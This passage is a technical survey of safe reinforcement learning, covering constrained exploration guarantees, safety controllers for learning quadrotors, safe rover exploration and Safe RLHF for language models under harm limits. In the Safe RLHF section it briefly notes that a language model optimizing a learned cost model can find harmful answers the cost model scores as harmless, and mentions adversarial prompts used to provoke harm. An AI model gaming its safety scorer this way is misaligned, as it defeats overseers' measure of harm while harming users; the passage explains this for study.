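The margin $d - c_0$ between the limit and the safe policy's cost appears in the denominator of all the bounds for cautious learners. One step in Liu and colleagues' proof explains this. Suppose a learner tightens the limit by $\epsilon$ to protect itself against errors in its estimates. It can meet the tighter limit by following the safe policy with probability $\epsilon/(d-c_0)$ and the best permitted policy otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, this costs it at most

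$$\frac{\epsilon H}{d-c_0}$$

in expected reward. With a limit of 5, a safe cost of 1 and ten steps, tightening the limit by 0.1 loses at most 0.25. If the safe policy's cost were 4.9 instead, the same caution could lose all ten units of reward.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much more data a learner needs if its final policy must meet the limit exactly and not just nearly. Estimation errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. A learner that may miss both the limit and the best reward by $\epsilon$ needs estimates accurate to about $\epsilon$, and so a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. A learner that may not exceed the limit has to tighten it by at least its own estimation error, and it can afford to tighten it by only $\epsilon(d-c_0)/H$. It therefore needs about

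$$\Big(\frac{H}{d-c_0}\Big)^2$$

times as many samples. The factor is about 6 with a margin of 4 and ten steps, and 10,000 with a margin of 0.1. This calculation describes one way of being cautious and does not rule out a better one.

An engineer who supplies a safe policy should therefore choose one that stays well below the limit, even if it does its task badly. The learner will replace that policy anyway, and one that barely meets the limit leaves the learner almost no room to explore.

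### What "zero violation" promises

Bura and colleagues describe DOPE as learning "without violating the safety constraints". The theorem behind this has the form

$$P\big(J_c(\pi_k) \le d \;\text{ for all } k = 1,\dots,K\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that the learner runs has an expected cost within the limit. (DOPE's own theorem has $1-5\delta$, so a user who wants 95% confidence must set $\delta = 0.01$.)

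The outer probability concerns the data. In an unlucky run, the intervals do not contain the true values, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about any of the policies. The inner statement limits an average over the episodes that a policy might produce. For example, a streaming policy that uses the fast service at all ten steps in half of its episodes, and never in the other half, meets the limit of 5 exactly. Likewise, if the limit on risk is 0.01, a policy with exactly that risk is expected to fail ten times in 1,000 episodes, and those failures do not count as violations.

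Bura and colleagues' experiments also count violations by comparing the limit with each policy's expected cost, which the researchers can calculate because they built the simulator. A plot of zero violations therefore does not mean that no episode's cost exceeded 5.

The guarantee also depends on the information the user supplies. If an operator states that the path is risk-free, but a cyclist hits the robot there in 2% of episodes, the learner exceeds a limit of 0.01 from the first episode. It would keep taking the path for as long as the algorithm prescribes, because the opening phase assumes the operator is right.

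### A coin toss before each episode

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove the same kind of guarantee for an agent that must trade off several objectives, such as speed and energy use. With high probability, every policy their algorithm executes keeps the expected cost within a limit. The algorithm needs a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs. They call this assumption standard for this kind of guarantee and also attribute it to Stradi and colleagues (2025). For a self-driving car, they suggest that the safe policy could be a rule-based controller that avoids collisions and keeps to strict speed limits.

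Their algorithm first computes a promising candidate policy from optimistic estimates. It then works out a pessimistic upper bound $u$ on the candidate's cost. If $u$ exceeds the limit, the learner tosses a weighted coin before the episode and runs the known safe policy with probability

$$\psi = \frac{u-d}{u-c_0},$$

and the candidate otherwise. The weight makes the expected cost, counted with pessimistic figures, exactly equal to the limit. With $u = 0.05$, $c_0 = 0.002$ and $d = 0.01$, the learner runs the candidate in one episode out of six, and $\tfrac16 \times 0.05 + \tfrac56 \times 0.002 = 0.01$.

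For the untested ramp, this rule takes far fewer episodes than a fixed mixture. When the robot used the ramp in 1% of episodes, it needed about 29,900 episodes to collect 299 trials. Under the new rule, it uses the ramp more often as it completes more crossings without a fall. After ten such crossings, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 26% and the robot uses the ramp in about 4% of episodes. After 100, the bound is 3% and the share is 34%. If the robot never falls, it completes its 299 trials in about 1,560 episodes on average. If it gives up the ramp for good after a fall, its risk in each episode stays within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The rule shortens the wait between trials but does not make each trial safer.

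The guarantee applies to the mixture's risk before the coin is tossed. If the coin selects the candidate, the robot runs a whole episode under a policy that may have five times the permitted risk. Averaging over the toss lets the other policy's lower risk cancel this excess within a single episode. If the learner that alternated between risks of 0 and 0.02 instead tossed a fair coin before each episode, its total excess would fall from 5 to 0, although it would run the riskier policy about as often.

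For the final result, Li, Shu and colleagues average the visit frequencies of all the policies run during learning and recover a single policy from the average by division, which avoids such a draw between policies. Because the limit is linear in the frequencies, the average meets it if every policy did. For example, averaging the two courtyard policies in the proportion 60 to 40 gives the single policy that uses the ramp on 60% of wet days.

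The paper also covers the case where the user has a safe policy but does not know its cost. The learner can then run that policy to measure it. For the streaming task, with a margin of 4, a million planned episodes and 95% confidence, the paper's formula limits this phase to at most about 910 episodes. All of them are within the cost limit because the policy is safe, even before its cost is known.

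If the user has no safe policy either, the learner must find one first, and it may exceed the limit while searching. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this phase could last about 350,000 episodes in the streaming task. Afterwards every executed policy is within the limit, so the total violation stays below a constant. Li, Shu and colleagues add up only the excesses, so their result is stronger than the one Liu and colleagues proved for the signed total.

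An engineer would not need the search in the streaming task, because a device that never uses the fast service meets the limit on using it. Limits on resource use often have a safe policy of this kind. A moving car may not have one, since stopping in traffic can also cause a crash.

### Safety in every state visited

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, argue that zero violation in expectation is not enough if a single failure can do damage. Their example is a rover exploring unfamiliar ground on Mars. They want every state the rover visits to be safe, with high probability, from the first step on.

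Each cell of the map has an unknown safety score, and the rover may enter only cells whose score is at least a set threshold. It receives noisy measurements of the score where it stands. It is given a starting set of safe cells and a constant $L$ that limits how fast the score can change with distance. Suppose the threshold is 5, $L$ is 2 per metre, and the measurements show that one cell has a score of at least 9. Every cell within 2 metres then has a score of at least 5. The rover adds a cell to its permitted area only if the cell meets the threshold in this way and the rover can reach it and return through cells already certified. It next explores where the score is most uncertain along the edge of the permitted area.

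Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe cell, however long it runs. On grid worlds and real Martian terrain data, their method discovered nearly three times as many safe cells as an earlier method, took much less computing time, and never entered an unsafe cell.

The rover may never certify some safe cells, because it reduces noise by averaging measurements from neighbouring cells. If it averages over half a metre and the score can change by 2 per metre, the score stays uncertain by 1 however much data the rover collects.

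The stronger guarantee also requires knowing much more than a safe policy and its cost. The algorithm must be given a correct value of the constant $L$ and the exact cell to which each command will take the rover. The guarantee allows for randomness in the measurements but not in the movement, so a wheel that slips on loose sand could carry the rover into a cell it was supposed to avoid.

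## A quadrotor that learns without crashing

Murali and colleagues' method requires knowing exactly which cell each command will take the rover to. Nobody can predict the motion of a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) that precisely, because air currents affect how it responds. But engineers know roughly how it responds, and they may be able to say how large the errors can be. Claire Tomlin, a control engineer at Berkeley, and several colleagues used this knowledge to let real quadrotors learn by trial and error without hitting the floor. In one test, the learner began with a controller that let the aircraft fall.

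### A safety controller around the learner

A robot that learns on real hardware updates its controller from the data it collects, and a few misleading measurements could make its next action catastrophic. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, therefore leave safety to a second controller, which lets the learner's commands through while the robot is safe and replaces them when it is about to become unsafe.

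The safety controller aims to prevent failure under any disturbance within a known bound, rather than keep the risk below a limit set by the user. If the bound is large, the robot has to stay far from danger and has little room to learn, but the protection may fail if the bound is too small. Gillula and Tomlin's method therefore estimates the disturbances during flight, separately for different states, and periodically recalculates where the robot may go. Their quadrotor learned an altitude controller that outperformed the one they had tuned by hand.

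*Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013) also applied the wrapper to a quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. Losing sight of the vehicle counted as failure, and the designer had to supply a bound on the vehicle's movements.

Earlier experiments relied on improvised protection. Fisac and colleagues mention a pilot who could take over a learning helicopter, an empty test track for a car that practised sliding, and a net around an acrobatic quadrotor. They add that handing control to a pilot is a well-known cause of accidents.

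### A game against the worst disturbance

Fisac and colleagues begin with an approximate physical model. For vertical flight, the state $x$ consists of the altitude $x_1$ and the vertical velocity $x_2$:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x).$$

The controller chooses the thrust $u$, between 0 and 1, and gravity $g$ is $-9.8$ m/s². The researchers found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by putting the aircraft on a scale and measuring how much lighter it became at different thrusts. The disturbance $d(x)$ represents every force the model omits. Its value is unknown but must lie within a bound $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$.

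The quadrotor must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. Let $l(x)$ be its distance to the nearer of the two, with a negative sign if it has gone past. The method treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep this distance large and the disturbance tries to make it small. The value of the game is

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controller}}\;\min_{\text{disturbance}}\;\big[\text{smallest } l \text{ from now on}\big].$$

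In discrete time, one could calculate it by starting with $V_0 = l$ and repeating

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\; \max_u \min_{d\in\hat{\mathcal D}(x)} V_k(x')\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state, until the values stop changing. This resembles the dynamic programming for the Mars landing, but with the worst disturbance in place of an average over disturbances. Fisac and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, on a grid of states. The safe set consists of all states where $V(x) \ge 0$.

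Suppose full thrust can accelerate the quadrotor upwards at 5 m/s² after subtracting gravity, and the disturbance can change this by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case the quadrotor can slow a fall at only 3.5 m/s², so if it is falling at 2 m/s it needs $2^2/(2\times 3.5) = 0.57$ metres to stop. At an altitude of 1 metre, $V$ is 0.43, because full thrust will stop the fall at least 0.43 metres above the floor. At 0.5 metres the quadrotor is already outside the safe set, although it has not hit anything.

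| Assumed bound on the disturbance | Height needed to stop a fall at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 m |
| ±1.5 m/s² | 0.57 m |
| ±3 m/s² | 1.00 m |
| ±4.5 m/s² | 4.00 m |

With the largest of these bounds, the quadrotor could never fall at 2 m/s in a room 2.8 metres high. With a bound above ±5 m/s², even full thrust might not hold it up, and the safe set would be empty.

The calculation also gives $\kappa^*(x)$, the best action in each state $x$ against the worst disturbance. The quadrotor takes this action whenever $V(x)$ is zero or less, and otherwise follows the learner's current policy.

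If the learner turned off the motors while hovering at 1.5 metres, the safety controller in this example would take over after about 0.28 seconds, at a height of 1.1 metres. If the disturbance were then zero, the quadrotor would stop falling about 0.33 metres above the floor.

The learner can choose any action while the quadrotor is inside the safe set, so the method works with any learning algorithm and any starting policy. The guarantee holds from the first moment of flight, but it covers the learned policy and the safety controller together. The learned policy has no guarantee of its own, so the operator cannot remove the safety controller even after training ends.

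### Estimating the disturbance in flight

A designer who knows little about the disturbance has to start with a wide bound. To narrow it, Fisac and colleagues compare each measured acceleration with the model's prediction and treat the difference as a measurement of $d(x)$. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a whole function from measurements at some points. At every state it gives a mean $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is usually larger far from the data. The new bound is

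$$\hat{\mathcal D}(x) = \big[\bar d(x) - z\sigma(x),\; \bar d(x) + z\sigma(x)\big],$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

For example, if the mean is −0.3 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.2, the disturbance probably lies between −0.69 and 0.09. If it does, the quadrotor can slow a fall at 4.31 m/s² or more, instead of 3.5, and the height it needs to stop from 2 m/s shrinks from 0.57 to 0.46 metres. Recalculating $V$ with the new bounds gives the learner more room near the floor.

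The 95% confidence applies to each state separately. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the probability that the bound holds at all of them would be 28%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the true probability is higher, but 95% is still not the probability that the whole safe set is correct or that a flight will avoid a crash.

### When measurements contradict the model

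Fisac and colleagues prove that the quadrotor can stay safe even if the bound is wrong in some states. The states where $V$ equals some value $\alpha \ge 0$ form a boundary that the quadrotor must cross to reach a less safe state. If the true disturbance lies within the bound at every state on this boundary, the safe action can always turn the quadrotor back there. Suppose the model is badly wrong just above the floor but correct wherever $V = 0.3$. A quadrotor that always takes the safe action at $V = 0.3$ never enters the region where the model is wrong.

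It is uncertain which of these boundaries are reliable. Ideally, the controller would use all measurements so far to calculate the probability that at least one boundary between the current state and the edge of the safe set is reliable. Fisac and colleagues argue that if it took the safe action whenever this probability fell to 0.99, the probability of staying safe for the rest of the flight would be at least about 0.99 under the statistical model. This would nearly be a chance constraint with a risk limit of 1%. But each boundary contains infinitely many states, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 at once.

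In flight they use a simpler test. At each moment the controller calculates the probability, given the latest measurements, that the disturbance at the current state is within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the controller takes the safe action, even in the middle of the safe set. Suppose the bound came from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements move the mean to 0.8, the probability drops from 95% to about 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety controller takes over and moves the quadrotor towards states with a higher $V$. The learner regains control once the probability rises back to the threshold.

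This test guarantees only that the safe action keeps $V$ from falling at that moment with at least the calculated probability. It does not bound the probability of a later crash.

*Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier version. When a measured disturbance comes too close to the edge of the bound, the controller raises the lowest permitted value of $V$ to the value at the current state. The quadrotor must then stay out of any state that is less safe than the current one according to the model. Further disturbances near the edge can raise this level again, and it returns to zero only after the method has fitted a new model.

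### The flights

Fisac and colleagues first tested the wrapper with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no online check. A quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. Its learned controller started with all weights at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to hover a little above the floor.

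For some time the quadrotor stayed near the edge of the safe set, with control switching rapidly between the two controllers. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed towards its target, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the required path. The safety controller then stepped in only during the steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed. One flight without a crash is weak evidence about rare failures, as with the 299 trials on the ramp, so the case for the method depends more on the calculation and its assumptions than on the flight.

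In another test, the quadrotor also learned the disturbance. It fitted its first Gaussian process after 10 seconds of flight and began using the resulting safe set about two seconds later. This set was too large because the model had too little data. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the floor. A model fitted to the first 20 seconds of flight gave a smaller set, though still larger than the initial one, and the quadrotor went back to following its path.

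The two sets of measurements show why an online check matters even if the designer starts with a cautious bound. Akametalu and colleagues say that earlier methods assumed each newly learned safe set would still lie inside the true one, and that this assumption often fails in practice.

The fan test exposed a lighter quadrotor to a force that the model did not include. The quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path, with a bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the ground, aimed at the aircraft from the side and slightly upwards. The quadrotor had to use more of its power to stay level, which changed its vertical motion, especially near the floor. It struck the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with the check it detected the mismatch on the way down and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

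The fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, which left some time for the check to respond. A sudden gust 10 centimetres above the floor would leave much less. Fisac and colleagues call the result strong evidence that their local test is effective beyond what they can prove. They compared one flight with the check and one without, which shows that the mechanism can work, but two flights are too few to estimate a crash rate.

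Akametalu and colleagues had earlier tried a model that was wrong everywhere, by starting with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than in their other experiment. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice within a minute. With the check, it kept raising its safety level until it reached the safest state on its grid, where it waited for a new model.

The braking example suggests how such a crash happens. Suppose the assumed bound is ±0.15 m/s² and the true disturbance is −1.5 m/s². If a quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s, the safety controller applies full thrust only when it is 0.41 metres above the floor, exactly as the calculation prescribes. The quadrotor needs 0.57 metres to stop, so it hits the floor at about 1 m/s.

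### What the protection costs

The safety controller can slow down learning. Fisac and colleagues' algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, so when the safety controller overrides a command, the algorithm learns little about what that command would have done. A learner that ignores the edge of the safe set may also steer towards it repeatedly.

Akametalu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the learner a penalty that grows without limit as the state approaches the edge. They tested it on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole and balance it without leaving a one-metre track. With the penalty, the learner learned the task sooner and the safety controller intervened less. The penalty affects only what the learner tries to do, so the guarantee still comes from the safety controller's override.

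The method also needs accurate measurements of the current state, because the theory assumes that the controller knows the full state. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position and velocity. Outdoors, a 20-centimetre error in the altitude estimate could let a quadrotor leave the safe set without its controller detecting this.

Computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, the two-variable vertical model has 10,000 states, a model with four variables has 100 million, and one with ten has $10^{20}$. In the experiments, an on-board controller kept the quadrotor level so that the learner and the safety calculation only had to handle vertical flight. Akametalu and colleagues included rotor speed as a third variable because the rotors respond to commands with a delay. The Gaussian process also takes time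 to compute, and this time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes eight times as long.

*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) extends the approach to larger models. It demonstrates online updates of safe sets on a ten-variable quadrotor model near hover, in unknown wind, for which the direct calculation would be intractable. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, instead learn a safe policy in simulation and use it to generate safe sets while the robot is running. This avoids much of the calculation, but the sets then depend on a learned policy as well as a model.

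The most serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only if the true disturbance stays within the disturbance bound. If it doesn't, the safe action may not be able to keep the quadrotor in the safe set. Estimating the bound from data helps with ordinary errors but less with rare ones. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, a Caltech doctoral thesis, finds that widely used uncertainty models can be highly inaccurate at predicting rare events.

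In a model with normally distributed gusts, the probability of a gust more than five standard deviations from the mean is about one in 1.7 million. If the actual gusts follow a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the probability is about one in 300. The two distributions can look much alike in a short test flight.

### Being able to return

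Moldovan and Abbeel use a different kind of prior knowledge in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Many theories of exploration assume ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and a broken robot cannot return to earlier states, so they require the agent to preserve its ability to return.

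The agent has beliefs about where its actions lead. It may follow an exploration policy only if, under these beliefs, the probability that it will still be able to return to its starting state meets a required minimum. Among the policies that qualify, it looks for the one that explores most, using a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

Suppose a rover at the rim of a crater estimates an 80% probability that it could climb back out. If the required probability is 95%, it isn't allowed to go down. It can try shorter slopes nearby, from which it is almost certain to return. Success there may raise its estimate for the crater above 95%, but only if its beliefs link wheel grip on one slope to wheel grip on another, rather than treating every slope as a separate unknown.

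Finding the best policy under this condition is hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm searches only some of the policies it can guarantee are safe, and may miss a better one. In their experiments, which included a map of Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods. Fisac and colleagues admire the analysis but object that the paper does not discuss how to update the beliefs in practice during operation. They also object that its simple grid worlds leave out the dynamics that make many real systems dangerous. A falling quadrotor, for instance, cannot simply stop and go back the way it came.

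The requirement to return to the start is sometimes stricter than the requirement to stay in a safe set, and sometimes looser. A rover that drives down a step into a wide, harmless valley may be safe there indefinitely, but it violates the return requirement if it cannot climb back. A rover may also be able to return after a collision that bends its antenna, so a designer who cares about such damage has to forbid it separately.

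The rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) estimates the safety of each move with a Gaussian process. Like Murali and colleagues' later rover, it makes a move only if the move both is safe and leaves a safe way back. The test area was 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a crater and a hill.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe moves with a safe way back | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
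| Safe moves, no return requirement | soon reached a place with no safe path onwards |
| Return requirement, no check on safety | treated every state as reachable |
| Random exploration | eventually attempted an unsafe move |

The rover that lacked the return requirement became useless even though it did not crash, and on Mars that would also end the mission. The full method avoided some safe states near the crater because it needed more data to classify them with enough confidence.

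### Starting from a conservative policy

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious policy instead of a safe set or a way back. The robot switches to this policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost would reach the limit. The policy serves the same purpose as the quadrotor's safe action, but it does not require a calculation over a grid of states.

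The pessimistic estimate ought to use the worst model that is still consistent with the data. Searching for that model is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues run the cautious policy in the average learned model and add to each step's cost a penalty $\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$, where $\sigma_n$ measures the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes. They prove that the result is at least as high as the true expected cost if

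$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the statistical model, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence interval, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each step.

This weight can be very large. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is 5,940. If the uncertainty were the same everywhere, it would have to be below about 0.00004 to keep the penalties alone from exceeding a limit of 25 at the start of an episode. Until the uncertainty fell that low, the robot would begin each episode with the cautious policy. A smaller weight might be enough in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

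SOOPER does most of its learning inside the learned model, where failures do no harm. Whenever a simulated action would make the real robot switch to the cautious policy, the episode ends with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still collect. If that estimate is 6, an action that stays within the limit and leads to a further reward of 10 is better than one that triggers the switch. The new policy therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can get more than 6, and otherwise to leave the rest of the episode to the cautious policy.

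The simulated problem has no separate cost limit because the switch already keeps the cost within bounds. Wendl and colleagues can therefore train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a multiplier. They also bound the total reward lost over all episodes, whereas some earlier methods had a bound only for the policy at the end of training.

The researchers report that SOOPER clearly outperformed other safe exploration methods in both safety and reward on Safety Gym and another set of benchmark tasks. The starting policies came from simulators or from previously collected data. They also tested SOOPER on real hardware. SOOPER can handle more complex tasks than a quadrotor restricted to a computed safe set, but its guarantee for each episode is weaker because it limits only the expected cost.

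### Assumptions that remain in 2026

Wendl and colleagues' theorem requires known upper bounds on how sharply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and on how complicated the dynamics can be. Data cannot confirm these bounds. The steepest change a robot has measured shows only that the true bound is at least that large. For example, a robot may find that its braking distance varies little across a dry floor, but a wet patch a few centimetres further on can double it.

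The other methods from 2026 also depend on limits that someone must supply in advance, such as Vignola and colleagues' bound on the error of a prior model or Yang and colleagues' sets of possible next states.

Wendl and colleagues keep only the models that are consistent with the data from every episode so far. The set of models can only shrink, so if it ever excludes the true dynamics, later data cannot restore them and the theorem no longer applies. Fisac and colleagues' method can correct this kind of mistake because it fits a new bound, which may be wider than the old one. In the flight with the oversized safe set, the correction took several seconds, during which the quadrotor depended on a local check that does not guarantee safety for the rest of the flight.

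## Language models trained under a limit on harm

A language model is also a policy. Its state is a prompt, and its action is an answer, which it samples one word or word fragment at a time. No instrument measures the harm in an answer the way motion capture measured the quadrotor's height, so the cost has to come from people's judgments. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used such judgments to train a language model under an expected-cost constraint. As far as they knew, they were the first to do this.

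Training a language model under a limit on harm builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to adapt a language model to what people want. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

### Separate judgments of help and harm

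Suppose a user asks how to break into a house. A detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so an annotator who gives one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators first marked an answer as harmful if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or invasion of privacy. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset. Annotators agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single preference.

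The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, fitted so that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))}}.$$

An answer that scores 1 higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons. The cost model $C(x,y)$ learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, but gives higher scores to more harmful answers. An extra term in its training loss pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

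### A limit on the average score

Dai and colleagues wanted $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer the model might give. Because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; E\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\big[C(x,y)\big] \le -d.$$

The average is over a set of training prompts and the model's randomly sampled answers. Dai and colleagues introduced $d$ to control the probability of a harmful answer. A larger $d$ may well lower that probability, but the constraint does not bound it.

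Suppose $d = 3$. One model's answers all have a cost of −2, so none are harmful, but the model does not meet the limit. Another model's answers have a cost of −5 in 90% of cases and +10 in the other 10%. Its average cost is −3.5, which meets the limit, although one answer in ten is harmful.

Markov's inequality doesn't help here, because it requires costs that are never negative, and very harmless answers have large negative costs that can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Even if no cost could be below −20, an average of −3 would allow up to 85% of answers to have a cost of zero or more.

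Harm can also be concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. If 2% of the prompts concern self-harm and every answer to them has a cost of 10, while all other answers have a cost of −4, the average cost is −3.72. The model meets the limit and still gives a harmful answer to everyone who asks about self-harm.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero. Safe answers therefore cannot offset unsafe ones, and one can count the unsafe answers in a batch.

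### Three rounds of training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each of three rounds, they collected answers from the latest version, had annotators judge them, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the language model further. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the data. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

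The learner maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and adjusts the multiplier by

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\bar C + d\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of recent costs. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a limit of −3, an average cost of −1 raises the multiplier to about 1.08, and an average of −5 lowers it to about 0.92. The logarithm keeps it positive. As with the simulated robots, the multiplier responds to costs that the learner has already measured, so the rule does not keep the policies tried along the way within the limit.

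Annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared answers directly, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. The harmful share comes from human labels, so it is better evidence about safety than the constraint. But it was measured on one set of prompts, many of them written to provoke harm, so the share might be lower for ordinary users and higher for determined attackers.

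Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and found that none balanced the two aims as well as the adjusted multiplier. In theory, if a fixed weight equals the right multiplier, the constrained optimum is among the best policies for that weight. The advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or a good fixed weight may lie between the seven they tried.

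A cost model trained on data from all three rounds misjudged whether an answer was safe about one time in seven. A language model that learns to lower its predicted cost may find harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, and these also help it meet the limit.

Later papers change several parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost only when the model produces an answer.

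### A test before the model is accepted

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the final model meets even the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds such a guarantee by testing the model on prompts set aside before training.

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model with a multiplier under a pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be at most $\tau$.
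3. Run the resulting model on the $m$ test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost,

$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence $1-\delta$.

4. Accept the model if $U \le \tau$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer might keep the old model.

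Suppose the limit is 0, the test set has 4,000 prompts, the standard deviation is 8 and $\delta = 0.1$. The bound is then about 0.16 above the measured average. A model with an average of −0.1 fails, and one with −0.3 passes. The pessimistic constraint in step 2 sets the training target well below the limit, so that the model is likely to pass.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. The method can also return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. The guarantee applies after learning and still limits only the average cost. If the costs in the example followed a normal distribution, almost half of the answers from the model that passed would have a cost above zero.

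The proof assumes that the test prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for instance when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The proof also assumes that the average cost on the test set is normally distributed. This is usually a good approximation with thousands of prompts, but it can be poor if a few rare answers have extremely high costs.

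Choosing among several models weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests five models that are all just over the limit, each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%.

Another difficulty is that a cost limit of zero may not separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the extra term that placed harmful answers above zero. Adding 5 to every cost would leave every predicted comparison the same, so comparisons cannot determine the cost at which harm begins. The theorem holds for whatever scores the cost model produces, even if zero does not mark that point.

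The same kind of test could bound the probability of a harmful answer directly. If annotators checked all 4,000 test answers and found none harmful, the calculation used for the ramp would show, with 90% confidence, that at most 0.06% of answers to such prompts are harmful. This would replace the cost model with human judgment but require much more labelling.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They repeated the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest model at $\delta = 0.1$, and it never returned a model over the limit. If the trials were independent, a method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in only about 4% of such experiments. But the trials reused data from the same pool. Every model also passed the test, so the experiment provides no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

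Another experiment tested five increasingly strict limits, from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the first three but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. Each setting had only one run.

### Keeping every tried policy within the limit

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim for a guarantee that holds during learning. They require every policy the learner runs to meet the limits, including the slightly altered copies it runs only to find out which way to change its parameters.

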